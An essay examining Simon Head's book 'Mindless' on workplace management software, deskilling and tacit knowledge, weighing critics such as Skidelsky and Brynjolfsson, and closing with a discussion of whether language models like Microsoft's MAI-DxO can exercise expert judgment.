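# Simon Head's "Mindless": machine expertise, human judgment and deskilled work

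## What Head says machines cannot capture

Simon Head's *Mindless: Why Smarter Machines Are Making Dumber Humans* (2014) is about the management software that large organisations use to direct and monitor their staff. Head is a journalist turned academic, with posts at New York University and at St Antony's College, Oxford. His earlier book, *The New Ruthless Economy* (2003), was on a similar subject. In *Mindless* he argues that these programs, which he calls Computer Business Systems (CBSs), have come to override the expertise of the people who work under them and to take the skill out of middle-class jobs. He thinks the systems do worst in health care, education, customer relations and the management of employees, where the work involves dealing with people.

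"Mindless" is about how firms use machines, and Head gives his views on machine intelligence mostly in passing. One is that skilled work depends partly on know-how that nobody can fully write down as rules. The other is that any intelligence workplace software seems to have belongs to the managers who decided what it should do. The history Head gives, which starts with an American engineer in the 1880s, helps explain both views.

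### From the factory to the office

The engineer was Frederick Winslow Taylor, and his system of workplace control was scientific management, or Taylorism. Managers split a job into steps, time each step, and write a routine that workers must follow exactly and under close watch. The system also aimed to move as much of the worker's skill and know-how as possible to the engineer and the machine, as Brand (2005) explains in *Working in the digital age*, a review of Head's earlier book. Head describes Taylorism as the division of labour "pushed to its logical extreme", a line the economic historian Robert Skidelsky quotes in *The Programmed Prospect Before Us*, his review of *Mindless*.

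Employers next applied Taylor's system to offices. By the early twentieth century, some offices had grown so large that employers worried about waste and slack discipline, according to *Scientific Management in the Office*, a book chapter on clerical work. In *Scientific office management* (1917), William Henry Leffingwell, a disciple of Taylor, reported on firms that had tried the system on their clerks. Members of the movement around him also wanted to raise the office manager to the top rank of the firm, and used claims of technical expertise to do so, as Haigh describes in *Technology versus Technocracy in the Progressive Office in the United States, 1917-1931*.

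In his work on mail-order firms, for example, Leffingwell cut the motions needed to open a piece of mail from thirteen to six, and output doubled to 200 items an hour. Orders that did not fit the routine went to experts. Brand quotes Head as saying that Leffingwell and Taylor both thought employees were most efficient when they had as little scope as possible to decide things for themselves. But most office work was hard to standardise, because it had no moving assembly line to set the pace, and timing telephone calls or filing was cumbersome. Head argues that networked computers with workflow software removed that obstacle decades later.

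The managers who bought such software in the 1990s spoke of "reengineering", not of Taylor. In *Reengineering Work* (1990), the consultant Michael Hammer argued that companies had been using computers to speed up old procedures when they should have been scrapping them and designing new ones around the technology. One of his leading examples was Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer, where an application could pass through 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company instead gave each application to a single "case manager", whose workstation ran an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days. The company cut 100 field office positions, and case managers could handle more than twice the old volume of new applications.

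Hammer wrote that expert systems could help people with limited experience make sound decisions. Three years later, in *Reengineering the Corporation*, he and James Champy went further, writing that the systems would allow "relatively unskilled people to operate at nearly the level of highly trained experts". Head cites this sentence, and Brand repeats it.

Head had already written about one of these case studies in "The New, Ruthless Economy", a 1996 essay for The New York Review of Books. In his account, IBM Credit, which lends to buyers of IBM products, gave the work of several specialist departments to one "deal structurer" at a terminal, and productivity rose a hundredfold. Hammer describes such employees as autonomous, no longer repeating one task while a supervisor watches. Head concluded from much the same arrangement that the software was doing the specialists' work. Hammer and Champy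 sold reengineering for a living, so their productivity figures deserve some caution. Even accurate figures could not settle this disagreement, because a case manager has wider duties than a clerk who performed one step but may still understand less about underwriting than the specialists whose rules the program applies.

The designers of these systems did not expect the rules to cover everything, and all of them kept human specialists for unusual cases. Leffingwell had experts for odd orders, IBM Credit kept a team for exceptional applications, and Mutual Benefit's case managers called on a senior underwriter or a physician when a case was tough.

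### Inside a Computer Business System

Head took the term Computer Business System from economists. In the introduction to *Mindless*, excerpted in Policy Options, he explains that vendors and consultants have sold much the same thing under the names enterprise systems, business process reengineering and enterprise resource planning. Head told Hoelterhoff (2014), a Bloomberg journalist, that the systems came partly out of the Second World War and the Cold War, when the commander of the US nuclear forces could have a live view of a whole sector. American Airlines brought the idea into civilian use in 1962, with a reservation system that fed data from travel agents and ticket offices into a central computer.

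A CBS joins three technologies. Computer networks link all employees' workstations, from a chief executive's in New York to those of claims processors in Bangalore. Data warehouses hold a running record of what employees do, which managers can compare in real time with the standards they have set. Expert systems take over work that used to need a trained person; in Head's words, quoted by Skidelsky, they "mimic human intelligence in performing the cognitive tasks" of personal services. The first two technologies let a manager watch a clerk closely, and the third lets the manager supply the clerk's decisions as well.

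An expert system has two parts, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*. The knowledge base holds facts and rules, mostly in if-then form, and the inference engine applies the rules to the facts of a case to draw a conclusion. A well-known example is MYCIN, which advises doctors on infectious diseases. *Advanced Information Systems* reproduces one of its rules: if the infection is primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), the culture came from a sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that the organism is bacteroides. The .7 is a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Specialists in microbial infection supplied the rules, and applying them to a patient's data took fairly simple processing.

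An invented example shows where the method stops. Suppose an internet provider gives its call-centre agents a script with four rules:

1. If the router's light is off, then tell the caller to check the power lead.
2. If the light is red, then tell the caller to restart the router.
3. If the light is green and one device cannot connect, then tell the caller to re-enter the password on that device.
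4. If the light is green and no device can connect, then run a line test.

A customer rings on a dry morning to report that the connection fails whenever it rains. The light is green and every device is online. The inference engine finds no rule whose conditions hold, so the agent's screen shows no advice. An agent who must keep to the script can either read out an answer that does not fit or end the call. A technician with a few years' experience of such lines would probably suspect water in an outdoor cable and ask where the cable enters the house.

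Science News' review of *Mindless* recounts a real case from Head's own experience. He phoned Microsoft about a computer problem and made quick progress with an agent who was free to improvise. When a hardware fault emerged, a Toshiba agent joined the call but had to follow a script and could not find the underlying problem. This is a single anecdote, and the Toshiba agent may simply have had the harder fault.

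The invented provider could add a fifth rule about rain, but somebody would first have to notice the pattern and put it into words.

### Know-how outside the rules

Head distinguishes process from practice. Process is "a series of operations and how they relate to one another", and practice is the tacit knowledge and skill that employees build up by doing the job. Skidelsky repeats both definitions in his review. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a skilled person uses but cannot fully state as rules. A CBS consists of process, and Head complains that when a firm installs one, process displaces practice.

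John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid had drawn the same contrast in *Balancing Act* (2000), an article adapted from their book *The Social Life of Information*. The New York Review of Books lists the book among the works Head reviewed there in 2007. Brown and Duguid's main example, the anthropologist Julian Orr's study of Xerox repair technicians, is better evidence than a bad phone call. The technicians were supposed to read the error code, look it up in the documentation and carry out the repair. The documentation assumed that machines behave predictably, but a large copier has quirks that depend on its age, its use and the room it stands in. Orr found that the technicians succeeded mainly by departing from the official procedure, and that following it exactly would soon have stopped their work.

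The technicians passed on much of what they knew over breakfast, in stories about difficult repairs. Orr watched one technician struggle with a new machine that gave a different error message each time it failed. None of the prescribed repairs worked. The technician called in a specialist, and the two spent an afternoon repeatedly running the machine until it crashed and comparing the failures with similar cases they remembered. Late in the day they found an explanation that fitted and a way to fix the machine.

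What Xerox did next fits Head's argument less well. The company built a database called Eureka for tips that technicians wrote and their peers vetted. It grew to about 30,000 records, and Brown and Duguid give an estimate that it saved $100 million. An engineer in Brazil was about to replace a $40,000 colour machine when a tip from Montreal led him to a defective 50-cent fuse. So technicians could write down a good deal of know-how that they had previously shared in conversation, once the company let them decide what was worth recording. Brown and Duguid accordingly want managers to balance process and practice, while Head concentrates on what happens when they don't. But a database of fixes cannot work out how to repair a fault that nobody has met before.

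Head's first claim therefore has a weak form, that written rules at any given moment lag behind what skilled people know, and a strong form, that no set of rules could ever catch up. Orr's fieldwork supports the weak form well. Head came nearest to the strong form in writing about American medicine in *The New Ruthless Economy*. Managed care organisations, which run medical services on business lines, were drawing up treatment protocols from large banks of clinical records and using them to limit what doctors could do. Head objected that medicine "does not yield a body of unequivocal rules and guidelines" with which managers could surround the physician, and he called this a basic truth of the discipline. Brand, who quotes the passage, finds Head unclear about the outcome, because he describes protocols that minimise the doctor's judgment but elsewhere states that the industrialisation of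 medicine has failed.

A lack of unequivocal rules does not by itself prevent anyone from building a medical expert system. MYCIN could use its rule about bacteroides even though the rule had a weight of 0.7. But the lack does weaken the case for using such rules as orders, since a manager who forbids a treatment because of a rule weighted 0.7 is claiming a certainty that the specialists never gave. Tacit knowledge is the deeper difficulty, and designers of expert systems have met it too. In *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, a thesis on the design of these systems, Whitley counts it among the problems that limit the construction and use of knowledge bases.

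If the strong form of the claim is true, it rules out the reengineers' larger promise. No expert system could raise an unskilled person to a specialist's level in all of the specialist's work, because the specialist could not state rules for part of it. Programs could still handle routine credit or insurance applications well. The claim also doesn't prove that machines cannot think, because it applies only to machines that depend on written rules. Machines that acquire know-how in another way, such as from examples, would require a separate argument.

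### Whose intelligence it is

Head's second claim does not depend on the first. If the call-centre agents had written their own script, it would not reflect any manager's preferences, but it would still not help the caller whose line goes down when it rains.

Head wrote in 2003 that Henry Ford and Taylor mostly wanted to control workers' bodily movements, while the scientific managers of his own day were also trying to control the minds of white-collar staff (quoted in a review by Spinuzzi (2004)). "Big Brother Goes Digital", his 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books, deals with "people analytics", software that collects data on employees' behaviour and scores it. Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped to develop a badge that records its wearer's tone of voice and body language, had praised such systems as more rational and reliable than their human counterparts.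 Head replied that the "intelligence" in them is that "of corporate managers with certain ideas about how their subordinates should behave". Managers tell programmers what they want, and the programmers write those preferences into the algorithms.

One of the essay's examples makes the point in arithmetic. Volometrix, a company that Microsoft bought in 2015, sold a measure of how efficiently employees keep up their contacts at work:

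Network Efficiency Index = hours spent emailing and meeting ÷ number of network connections

A colleague counts as a connection only above certain thresholds, including at least two interactions a month in groups of five people or fewer. Someone who spends ten hours a month in six-person meetings therefore adds ten hours to the top of the fraction and nothing to the bottom. Somebody chose the cutoff of five, since no fact about offices makes a group of five intimate and a group of six not, but the employee is shown the result as a measurement.

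The idea already appears in *Mindless*. In the introduction that Policy Options printed, Head writes that the systems enforce rules but do not make them; "they have no will of their own". He says the rules come from senior executives, suppliers such as IBM and SAP, and the company's own designers. The suppliers' share can be large. Carrigan (2015), in *technological drivers of institutional isomorphism*, reproduces a passage from Head's 2003 book about the advice to buy ready-made business processes from firms like SAP and Oracle. Head worries there that a small group of software designers will decide how millions of people do their jobs. This complicates the 2018 formula a little, since a manager who buys an off-the-shelf package also adopts the preferences of people outside the firm.

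The claim fits the Network Efficiency Index very well, but it fits Pentland's badges less closely. Pentland and a colleague wrote that the badges could predict behaviour from unconscious social signals. Such a pattern, if it exists, emerges from the data. A manager decides what to look for and what to do about it, but need not have known the pattern beforehand.

If Head is right, managers cannot claim that a score or a reprimand is neutral because a computer produced it, and nobody can present the effects of workplace software as the unavoidable result of technical progress. The software may still serve its designers' purposes better than a person would. Head was writing about particular products that companies were then selling, not proving anything about thinking, and he set aside "disembodied artificial intelligence" with the words "whatever that may look like".

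## Why Head thinks automation degrades expertise, and what critics reply

Managers who write their preferences into software presumably expect to gain something by it, and Head thinks the gain is cheaper labour. Hughey (2014), in *'Mindless' can be pretty depressing*, quotes a passage near the start of the book in which Head writes that companies use information technology to speed up work and also "to deskill labor, diminish its role, and so weaken its earning power". Head calls the widening gap between what workers produce and what they earn "the desired outcome". His reasoning runs in five steps:

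1. Managers, or the consultants and suppliers they hire, break a job into operations and write them down.
2. Software tells workers which operation comes next and times them against a target.
3. Workers have fewer occasions to decide anything for themselves.
4. Their skill stops growing or declines, and they lose bargaining power because a newcomer could follow the same instructions.
5. Output per hour rises while pay does not, and the employer keeps the difference.

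Head documents the first three steps, though his evidence varies a good deal from case to case. The fourth is mostly inference. For the fifth, he has national figures on output and pay, but he infers that workplace software helped cause the gap between them.

The profit in the last step comes from a lower labour cost per item, which is hourly pay divided by items handled per hour. Stephen Dallal, who collected goods from the shelves of an Amazon warehouse in Pennsylvania, saw his target rise from 75 items an hour to 150, according to an excerpt from *Mindless* in ZNetwork. If his wage stayed at $12 an hour, for example, the labour cost would fall from 16 cents an item to 8. The saving is the same whether or not Dallal lost any skill, so an employer can profit from the speed-up without the fourth step.

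### The evidence from five workplaces

Amazon is Head's harshest case. Handheld computers showed warehouse staff which route to walk and how long to take, and one temporary worker in his fifties had to pick 1,200 items in a ten-hour shift, or one every thirty seconds. Head relies on newspaper investigations, workers' own accounts and a lecture in which Amazon's operations chief told business students how managers map a process, look for waste and set a faster routine. These independent sources agree about the targets and the monitoring. But picking goods off shelves never required much expert judgment, and the people who failed were often just older and slower.

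Call centres are a better test. In a 2007 essay for The New York Review of Books, Head wrote that agents at companies such as TeleTech had to read a script word for word while software recorded the minutes they spent on calls, between calls and in the bathroom. Managers could speed up the work by reprogramming the time allowed. Head had studied the industry for his 2003 book, and Brand's review, *Working in the digital age*, mentions that companies that trained their agents thoroughly had low staff turnover and did well, which counts against the scripts. Head later cited a survey of Bell Canada staff in which 70 percent said they had difficulty serving a customer well while keeping the call short. Those employees could apparently still tell when they had served a customer well, but their targets discouraged them from acting on that judgment.

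In the mid-1990s, American managed care organisations relied on "utilization review", in which case managers without medical training compared a proposed treatment with guidelines, often from a proprietary database, and decided whether the insurer would pay. An outcry led large insurers, including Aetna, to announce in 2000 that they would stop. In 2007, doctors whom Head had first interviewed ten years earlier told him that case managers now interfered after the treatment instead, by refusing or reducing payment. Insurers also kept fees so low that doctors had to see more patients. According to figures Head takes from the medical historian Kenneth Ludmerer, by the mid-1990s some primary care physicians reported seeing as many as seventy patients a day, and doctors talked to each patient for eight minutes on average, less than half as long as a decade before.

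All this is fair evidence that insurers overrode doctors and hurried them. Head also cites a 1999 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which found that investor-owned health plans did worse than not-for-profit ones at preventing or treating cancer, diabetes and heart disease. But the two kinds of plan may differ in many ways besides how much they standardise care. Doctors also don't lose medical knowledge when a case manager overrules them.

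British academics' research was scored, although they had no script to follow. In a 2011 essay for The New York Review of Books, Head traces the scoring to the Balanced Scorecard, a method of managing by numerical "key performance indicators" that a Harvard accountant and a Boston consultant devised in the early 1990s. Universities entered 52,409 academics and more than 200,000 pieces of their work for the government's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise. Panels of specialists graded each piece on a four-point scale, and departments with poor grades received less money. A young historian told Head that the manager handling submissions looked first at a journal's influence and the number of citations. Richard Baggaley of Princeton University Press wrote that the pressure favoured safe journal articles over "big idea books".

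Baggaley was well placed to notice such a change, but his account and the historian's are testimony, and Head offers no before-and-after comparison of British scholarship. The academics also had more freedom than a call-centre agent, because they could still choose what to write, at the risk of costing their department money.

The Goldman Sachs case is harder to assess because summaries of Head's account differ on what went wrong. According to Kirkus Reviews, he holds that the bank's systems were a critical factor in "manipulating subprime mortgages" before the 2008 crisis. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, introducing an interview with him, says that traders and managers depended so heavily on algorithms that they gave up personal responsibility. Only the second version is about automation weakening judgment, since people with sound judgment can still manipulate a market. Maclean's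 reports that Head also claims the bank carried on long after human judgment would have found the risk too severe. To support that, he would need to show that bankers without such systems were more careful, and none of these summaries includes such a comparison.

### From lost judgment to lost pay

For the fourth step, Head argues that people improve by using their judgment. In his 2018 essay for The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the more workers have to meet preset targets and respond to real-time scores, the fewer chances they have to raise their earning power by refining "their judgment, experience, and skills". This is plausible, and it follows from his view that practice builds up on the job. But none of the five cases measures what workers could do both before the software arrived and some years afterwards.

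Head's pay figures look more dramatic than they are. In 2007 he calculated that American productivity growth exceeded real wage growth by 779 percent between 2001 and 2006. Because this figure compares two growth rates, it becomes enormous whenever wages barely rise. If pay rises 2 percent and productivity 17.6 percent, for example, the excess is 780 percent. According to his notes, Head also compared the output of all workers with the hourly earnings of only production and nonsupervisory workers. Pay did lag behind productivity, but these statistics don't show how much of the gap was due to software.

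Head's sequence ends in higher output and flat pay, but one of his own sources makes that last step doubtful for the professions. The McKinsey Global Institute found that American productivity gains between 1995 and 2000 came from only six of the economy's sixty sectors, mostly in retail, wholesale and the computer industry. In health care and banking, productivity growth slowed slightly. Head takes this as a sign that systems designed for moving goods work badly in services, and he may well be right. But it also means that his full sequence fits warehouses and shops much better than hospitals, where there was more expertise to lose.

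In *So, who is hitting your keys?* (Times Higher Education, 2004), a review of Head's 2003 book, Winston Fletcher listed other reasons why American workers' pay had fallen behind that of their bosses, including cheap immigrant labour and executives' skill at getting around regulators. Head's 2011 essay contains another reason, the use of less secure contracts. Texas A&M University drew up a profit-and-loss account for each member of its teaching staff. At one campus, an untenured lecturer in communications cost $43,447 a year and a colleague on the tenure track cost $82,969, although the lecturer brought in more teaching revenue. The university could make that saving without deskilling anybody.

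### Business culture and the German call centres

Head thinks computers can be used differently. According to Skidelsky's summary, he blames the "business culture", and he supports this with cases in which similar technology leaves skilled people in charge. One is Xerox's database of technicians' tips. Another is a system built by doctors and technologists at the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, which gives physicians the medical history of almost any resident of the city and warns of drugs that should not be combined, but leaves the final decision to the physician. Head cites a 2006 Rand Corporation estimate that this one system accounted for nearly half of the improvement in American health care quality attributable to information technology.

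Rich customers get something similar. Head describes a "concierge economy" in which doctors, bankers and other professionals give wealthy clients personal attention, with information systems that supplement the employees' skills. "There are no digital scripts at the Goldman Sachs private bank," he writes, in a line Skidelsky quotes. If scripts gave better service, a bank would presumably use them for its most valuable clients. Their absence suggests that firms use scripts elsewhere because they are cheap. But saving money is reasonable when a customer pays very little, and Head's example does not show that a firm could afford to treat everyone like a private-banking client.

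Virginia Doellgast's research on call centres is the best evidence Head has on this point, because the centres had much the same technology and faced similar cost pressure. *Collective Bargaining and High-Involvement Management in Comparative Perspective* (Doellgast 2008) combined nearly three hundred interviews with surveys of 472 American and 154 German centres. German employees can elect a works council, which has a legal veto over electronic monitoring. In German centres with both a works council and a union agreement, 90 percent of managers said supervisors listened to experienced agents' calls infrequently, compared with 34 percent in non-union American centres. Annual quit rates were 2 percent and 15 percent respectively.

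Head says these German workers could use their skills on their own terms and did not have to follow the scripts common in America. A later paper, *Collective voice under decentralized bargaining* (2010), supports him with four matched cases from the telecommunications industry. Both German companies gave agents broad skills and discretion, while both American companies divided the work narrowly and enforced tight discipline.

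The larger survey's results are more mixed. German centres with collective bargaining monitored their staff less than those without it, but did not give them significantly more discretion. Works councils without a union agreement made little difference even to monitoring. At one such company, managers wanted staff to work up to a hundred unpaid "training hours" a year and threatened to close sites that refused, and every works council eventually gave in. Yet German centres with no bargaining at all gave agents more say and monitored them less than non-union American centres did. Doellgast suggests that Germany's training system and its protection against dismissal give employers a reason to invest in staff. She also warns that a survey taken at one point in time cannot establish causation.

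So managers can run the same technology in very different ways, as Head says. But works councils contribute less to skilled work than he claims, and unions alone may not produce it. The American centres with unions had lower quit rates, but also fewer teams and narrower jobs.

Head's remedies are nonetheless mostly about power. In 2003 he recommended trade unions. In *Mindless* he calls for a "dominant coalition" of people who are losing out, from Walmart and Amazon staff to middle managers and ordinary professionals. He told Hoelterhoff, in the interview that Malay Mail carried, that the matter must become a great political issue, as it was under the New Deal. He accepts that a strong union at Amazon would raise costs and slow productivity growth, and that customers would lose far more money than employees gained. He argues for accepting these losses on moral grounds, because millions of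 working lives are being damaged.

### Brynjolfsson and McAfee's alternative

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, start from some of the same facts as Head. In *The Second Machine Age*, they argue that digital technology has created unprecedented wealth while median income has stagnated and a smaller share of people have jobs. They attribute this to what the machines can do. Brynjolfsson told WBUR (2014) that earlier technologies made human decisions more valuable, but some new ones replace the person who decides. He wanted people to adapt faster, by changing their skills, organisations and institutions, rather than "smash the machines, or slow down technology". In an essay for Talking Points Memo, *A Robot Future Doesn't Have To Be Scary*, they call themselves "mindful optimists" and recommend better infrastructure, immigration reform, support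 for entrepreneurs and a rethink of what governments tax.

Head's 2018 essay calls Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee propagandists. He counts eighteen references to Amazon in their two books, all about technological breakthroughs and none about how the company monitors its staff, and he found no mention of labour unions. He also accuses them of fatalism, quoting their advice to "let the technologies of the second machine age do their work". On his reading, they excuse the managers who choose how to use the technology and leave the state to support the workers who are harmed.

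The omissions are serious in books about technology and work. The charge of fatalism is less fair, since Brynjolfsson lists organisations among what has to change. Still, the measures in the Talking Points Memo essay are mainly for governments, and better roads or a different tax code would not stop a manager from making workers follow a script.

The two sides disagree about whether deskilling comes from the technology or from the people who deploy it. On the design of jobs, Doellgast's comparison supports Head. On pay, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's explanation does not require any employer to want weaker workers, only a machine that does some of their work more cheaply. Head claims more than that when he writes of a "desired outcome". He shows that companies benefit when output grows faster than pay, but a company can benefit from deskilling without having set out to cause it.

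### Skidelsky's objections

Skidelsky admired *Mindless* and thought Head had shown convincingly that control systems reach deep into the service sector. But he found Head "too inclined to take the claims of the engineering manuals for reality". Designers promise complete control, but workers find ways around it. In 2012, for example, flight attendants at Cathay Pacific threatened to stop smiling in response to an attempt to speed up their work. Skidelsky wished Head had questioned the designers about their aims or taken a job in a warehouse, as the journalist Carole Cadwalladr did at Amazon. The criticism is weaker where Head uses interviews and workers' testimony, as he does for doctors and Amazon, than where he infers what happens at work from a vendor's claims about its product.

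He also calls the book a lament for the 1950s and 1960s, and reminds readers that in Britain at that time cars often broke down and shops shut at weekends. That description fits the book's tone, but some of Head's examples are more recent. The German call centres date from the 2000s, and the Regenstrief system was still running when Head praised it.

Skidelsky's most damaging objection is that if software can reduce workers to something close to robots, a company has little reason not to buy robots instead. Amazon bought Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. He thinks most of the jobs Head describes require no intelligent behaviour, because managers supply the intelligence and workers follow rules for very simplified situations. A machine could follow those rules too. Head's coalition would then be fighting to improve jobs that are about to disappear. Skidelsky would rather see society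 turn the lost work into leisure, as John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1930.

This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the manuals. If workers constantly depart from the official procedure to get the job done, a machine that followed it exactly would do the job badly, as the Xerox technicians would have if they had followed theirs. Head came close to saying so in 2018, when he argued that tasks Brynjolfsson and McAfee dismiss as routine "may turn out to be just the opposite" where employers design systems to support the people doing them. That is a good reply for repair work and difficult customer calls, but it barely applies to the man picking 1,200 items a shift.

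### Whether anyone became "dumber"

The book's subtitle claims more than that automation deskills jobs. Deane Barker, reviewing *Mindless* on his own website, objected that Head "didn't prove that we're becoming dumber" and had only suggested that automation might make work worse and more degrading. Science News called the documentation thorough, but it also summarized the argument more modestly than the subtitle does, saying that workers acquire fewer skills and their wages stagnate.

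Barker is right about the literal claim, since much of Head's firmest evidence concerns strain. For example, his 2018 essay cites a University of Wisconsin study of seven AT&T-owned companies, in which intense monitoring led to a 27 percent increase in shoulder pain or stiffness. This is a good reason to object to the monitoring, but it isn't evidence about anyone's competence.

Deskilling can also mean losing the chance to use and develop a skill, and Head has better evidence for this. A call-centre agent who reads from a script all day does not practise diagnosing faults, and a newcomer who has only ever used a script may never learn how. To show that existing skill also decays, researchers would have to take the script away from experienced agents and compare their handling of an unfamiliar problem with that of agents who had worked without one.

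## Whether language models can exercise the judgment Head reserved for people

A language model could probably help the caller whose connection fails when it rains, even if nobody at the internet provider had written a rule about rain. Large language models are AI systems that answer using patterns learned from vast amounts of text, not hand-written rules. Head criticized expert systems in *Mindless*, so any conclusion about language models has to be inferred from his argument.

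### Learning from examples

MYCIN's designers had to get its rules from specialists, but the developers of a language model don't need any. In outline, they proceed like this:

1. They collect an enormous body of text, including textbooks, case reports and engineers' arguments on internet forums.
2. The model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next.
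3. A training procedure compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that word more likely.
4. After many repetitions, the developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on graded attempts at tasks.

The usual penalty in the third step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right word. Suppose a forum post describes a line that fails in wet weather, and the next word is "water". A model that gave "water" a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of 2.3, which falls to 0.7 if training raises the probability to 0.5. Nobody has to explain how rain affects an outdoor cable, and the developers usually can't find a rule about it inside the model afterwards.

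The argument from tacit knowledge assumes that experts know more than they can state, and that machines have only the know-how that somebody has stated. The first assumption may well be true, but the second is false of language models. A model can learn from a doctor's notes and letters, which record thousands of judgments that the doctor could not have reduced to rules.

A computer running a language model still follows rules for doing arithmetic. These are different from the rules an expert would have to state, just as the chemistry of a doctor's brain is different from a treatment protocol.

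A model that learns from text depends on what people have written down. It could learn a great deal from the tips in Xerox's Eureka database, but very little from the stories that technicians told over breakfast before the database existed. The argument from tacit knowledge still has force for skilled work that leaves hardly any written record.

### The Dreyfus brothers on expertise

Skidelsky, not Head, brought the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus into the discussion of *Mindless*. Skidelsky's review summarises Dreyfus as holding that computers cannot do anything that requires intelligent behaviour, because algorithms cannot adequately structure complex situations. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart set out the argument in more detail around 1997. It is the strongest philosophical case for the view that rules could never match skilled people, since it holds that experts can't state their rules because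 they aren't following any.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, describe five stages through which an adult learns a skill such as driving:

1. A novice follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. An advanced beginner also learns from examples to recognise things that words can't capture, such as the sound of a straining engine.
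3. A competent driver notices too many details to handle, so has to choose a plan that settles which of them matter, and feels responsible if it goes wrong.
4. A proficient driver feels at once that the car is entering a wet curve too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
5. An expert slows down by the right amount without deciding anything.

Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, thought an expert's rules had become automatic, like the steps in tying a shoe, and that a patient interviewer could recover them. But when he suggested a rule to experts, they would agree and then add that anyone who saw enough cases would find it wasn't true after all. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". The Dreyfuses reply that expertise is knowledge of those special cases. An expert who has to supply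 rules can only give the ones taught to beginners, and a program built from them will be competent at best.

The Dreyfus brothers' experimental evidence is thin. Stuart Dreyfus had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read aloud at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. This suggests strong players don't need conscious calculation, but Feigenbaum had never said the rules were conscious. The record of the programs is better evidence. Arthur Samuel worked for 35 years on a checkers program that used masters' rules of thumb, and by his own account it could beat any amateur but could only give better players a good contest.

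The argument is much stronger against MYCIN than against a language model. The Dreyfuses held that an expert's brain has stored the outcomes of tens of thousands of situations and sorted them into finer and finer classes, each with its own response. They cite an estimate that a master chess player can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. A machine that learns from huge numbers of examples does something at least loosely similar. The Dreyfuses predicted that researchers would abandon the attempt to build intelligent computers from "rules and features", a prediction that left other methods open.

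The rest of the Dreyfuses' argument concerns the role of emotion in learning. They claim that people become proficient only if they care how things turn out, taking risks and feeling their mistakes "in the pit of the stomach". A language model has never felt the fear of a skid, and learns about skids mainly from what people have written. The main question is whether learning such fine distinctions requires a stake in the outcome, or whether humans just happen to learn them that way. The Dreyfuses describe human learners well, but they give no separate reason to think that only such learners could acquire these distinctions. The natural way to find out is to give language models work that takes expert judgment.

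### Microsoft's simulated patients

Head called it a basic truth that medicine yields no unequivocal rules. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that runs on language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the design.

They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A physician or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the original article doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents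 a plausible result, since "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. Another model marks the final diagnosis against a rubric that physicians wrote. Physicians also reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the answer.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83 percent of these cases correctly, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 percent and 47 percent. Physicians who worked on the hard cases without textbooks or online references scored 22 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

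The 2025 version is more useful on the question of rules, because it also tested language models on their own:

| Who made the diagnosis (2025 version, hard cases) | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, median 12 years' experience | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, economical setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

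The instructions for o3 alone explained how to ask a question and order a test, but contained no medical rules. MAI-DxO adds some structure that people designed, in which a single model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, and another argues against the leading one. This improved accuracy by up to seven points, but o3 had most of the skill without it. Memory of the published cases is also unlikely to explain the whole result. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases out of the system's development, partly because many had appeared after the models' training ended.

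These scores are evidence against the view that a machine needs explicit rules to diagnose difficult diseases. They are weaker evidence on whether it can replace a doctor, because the *Journal*'s cases are exceptionally hard and a generalist who met one would normally call in specialists, whom the study left out. This objection applies less to the emergency cases.

A bigger limitation is that nobody in the simulation met a patient. Other doctors had already examined each one, decided what to record and put it into clinical language. The physicians in the study therefore couldn't use what a doctor might notice when a sick person walks in, which seldom gets written down. They also had no history with the patients, whereas a family doctor may know that one man never complains and that another comes in every winter with the same worry. A hospital could give a model some of this knowledge by opening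 its records, so the gap is partly one of information. But written cases can't show how well a model would learn the rest by talking to a nervous patient.

No one in the simulation had to treat the patient either, and the scores don't show whether anybody's health would improve. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a similar point about another *Science* study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He noted that the study's task was to offer a second opinion on possible diagnoses, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use MAI-DxO themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

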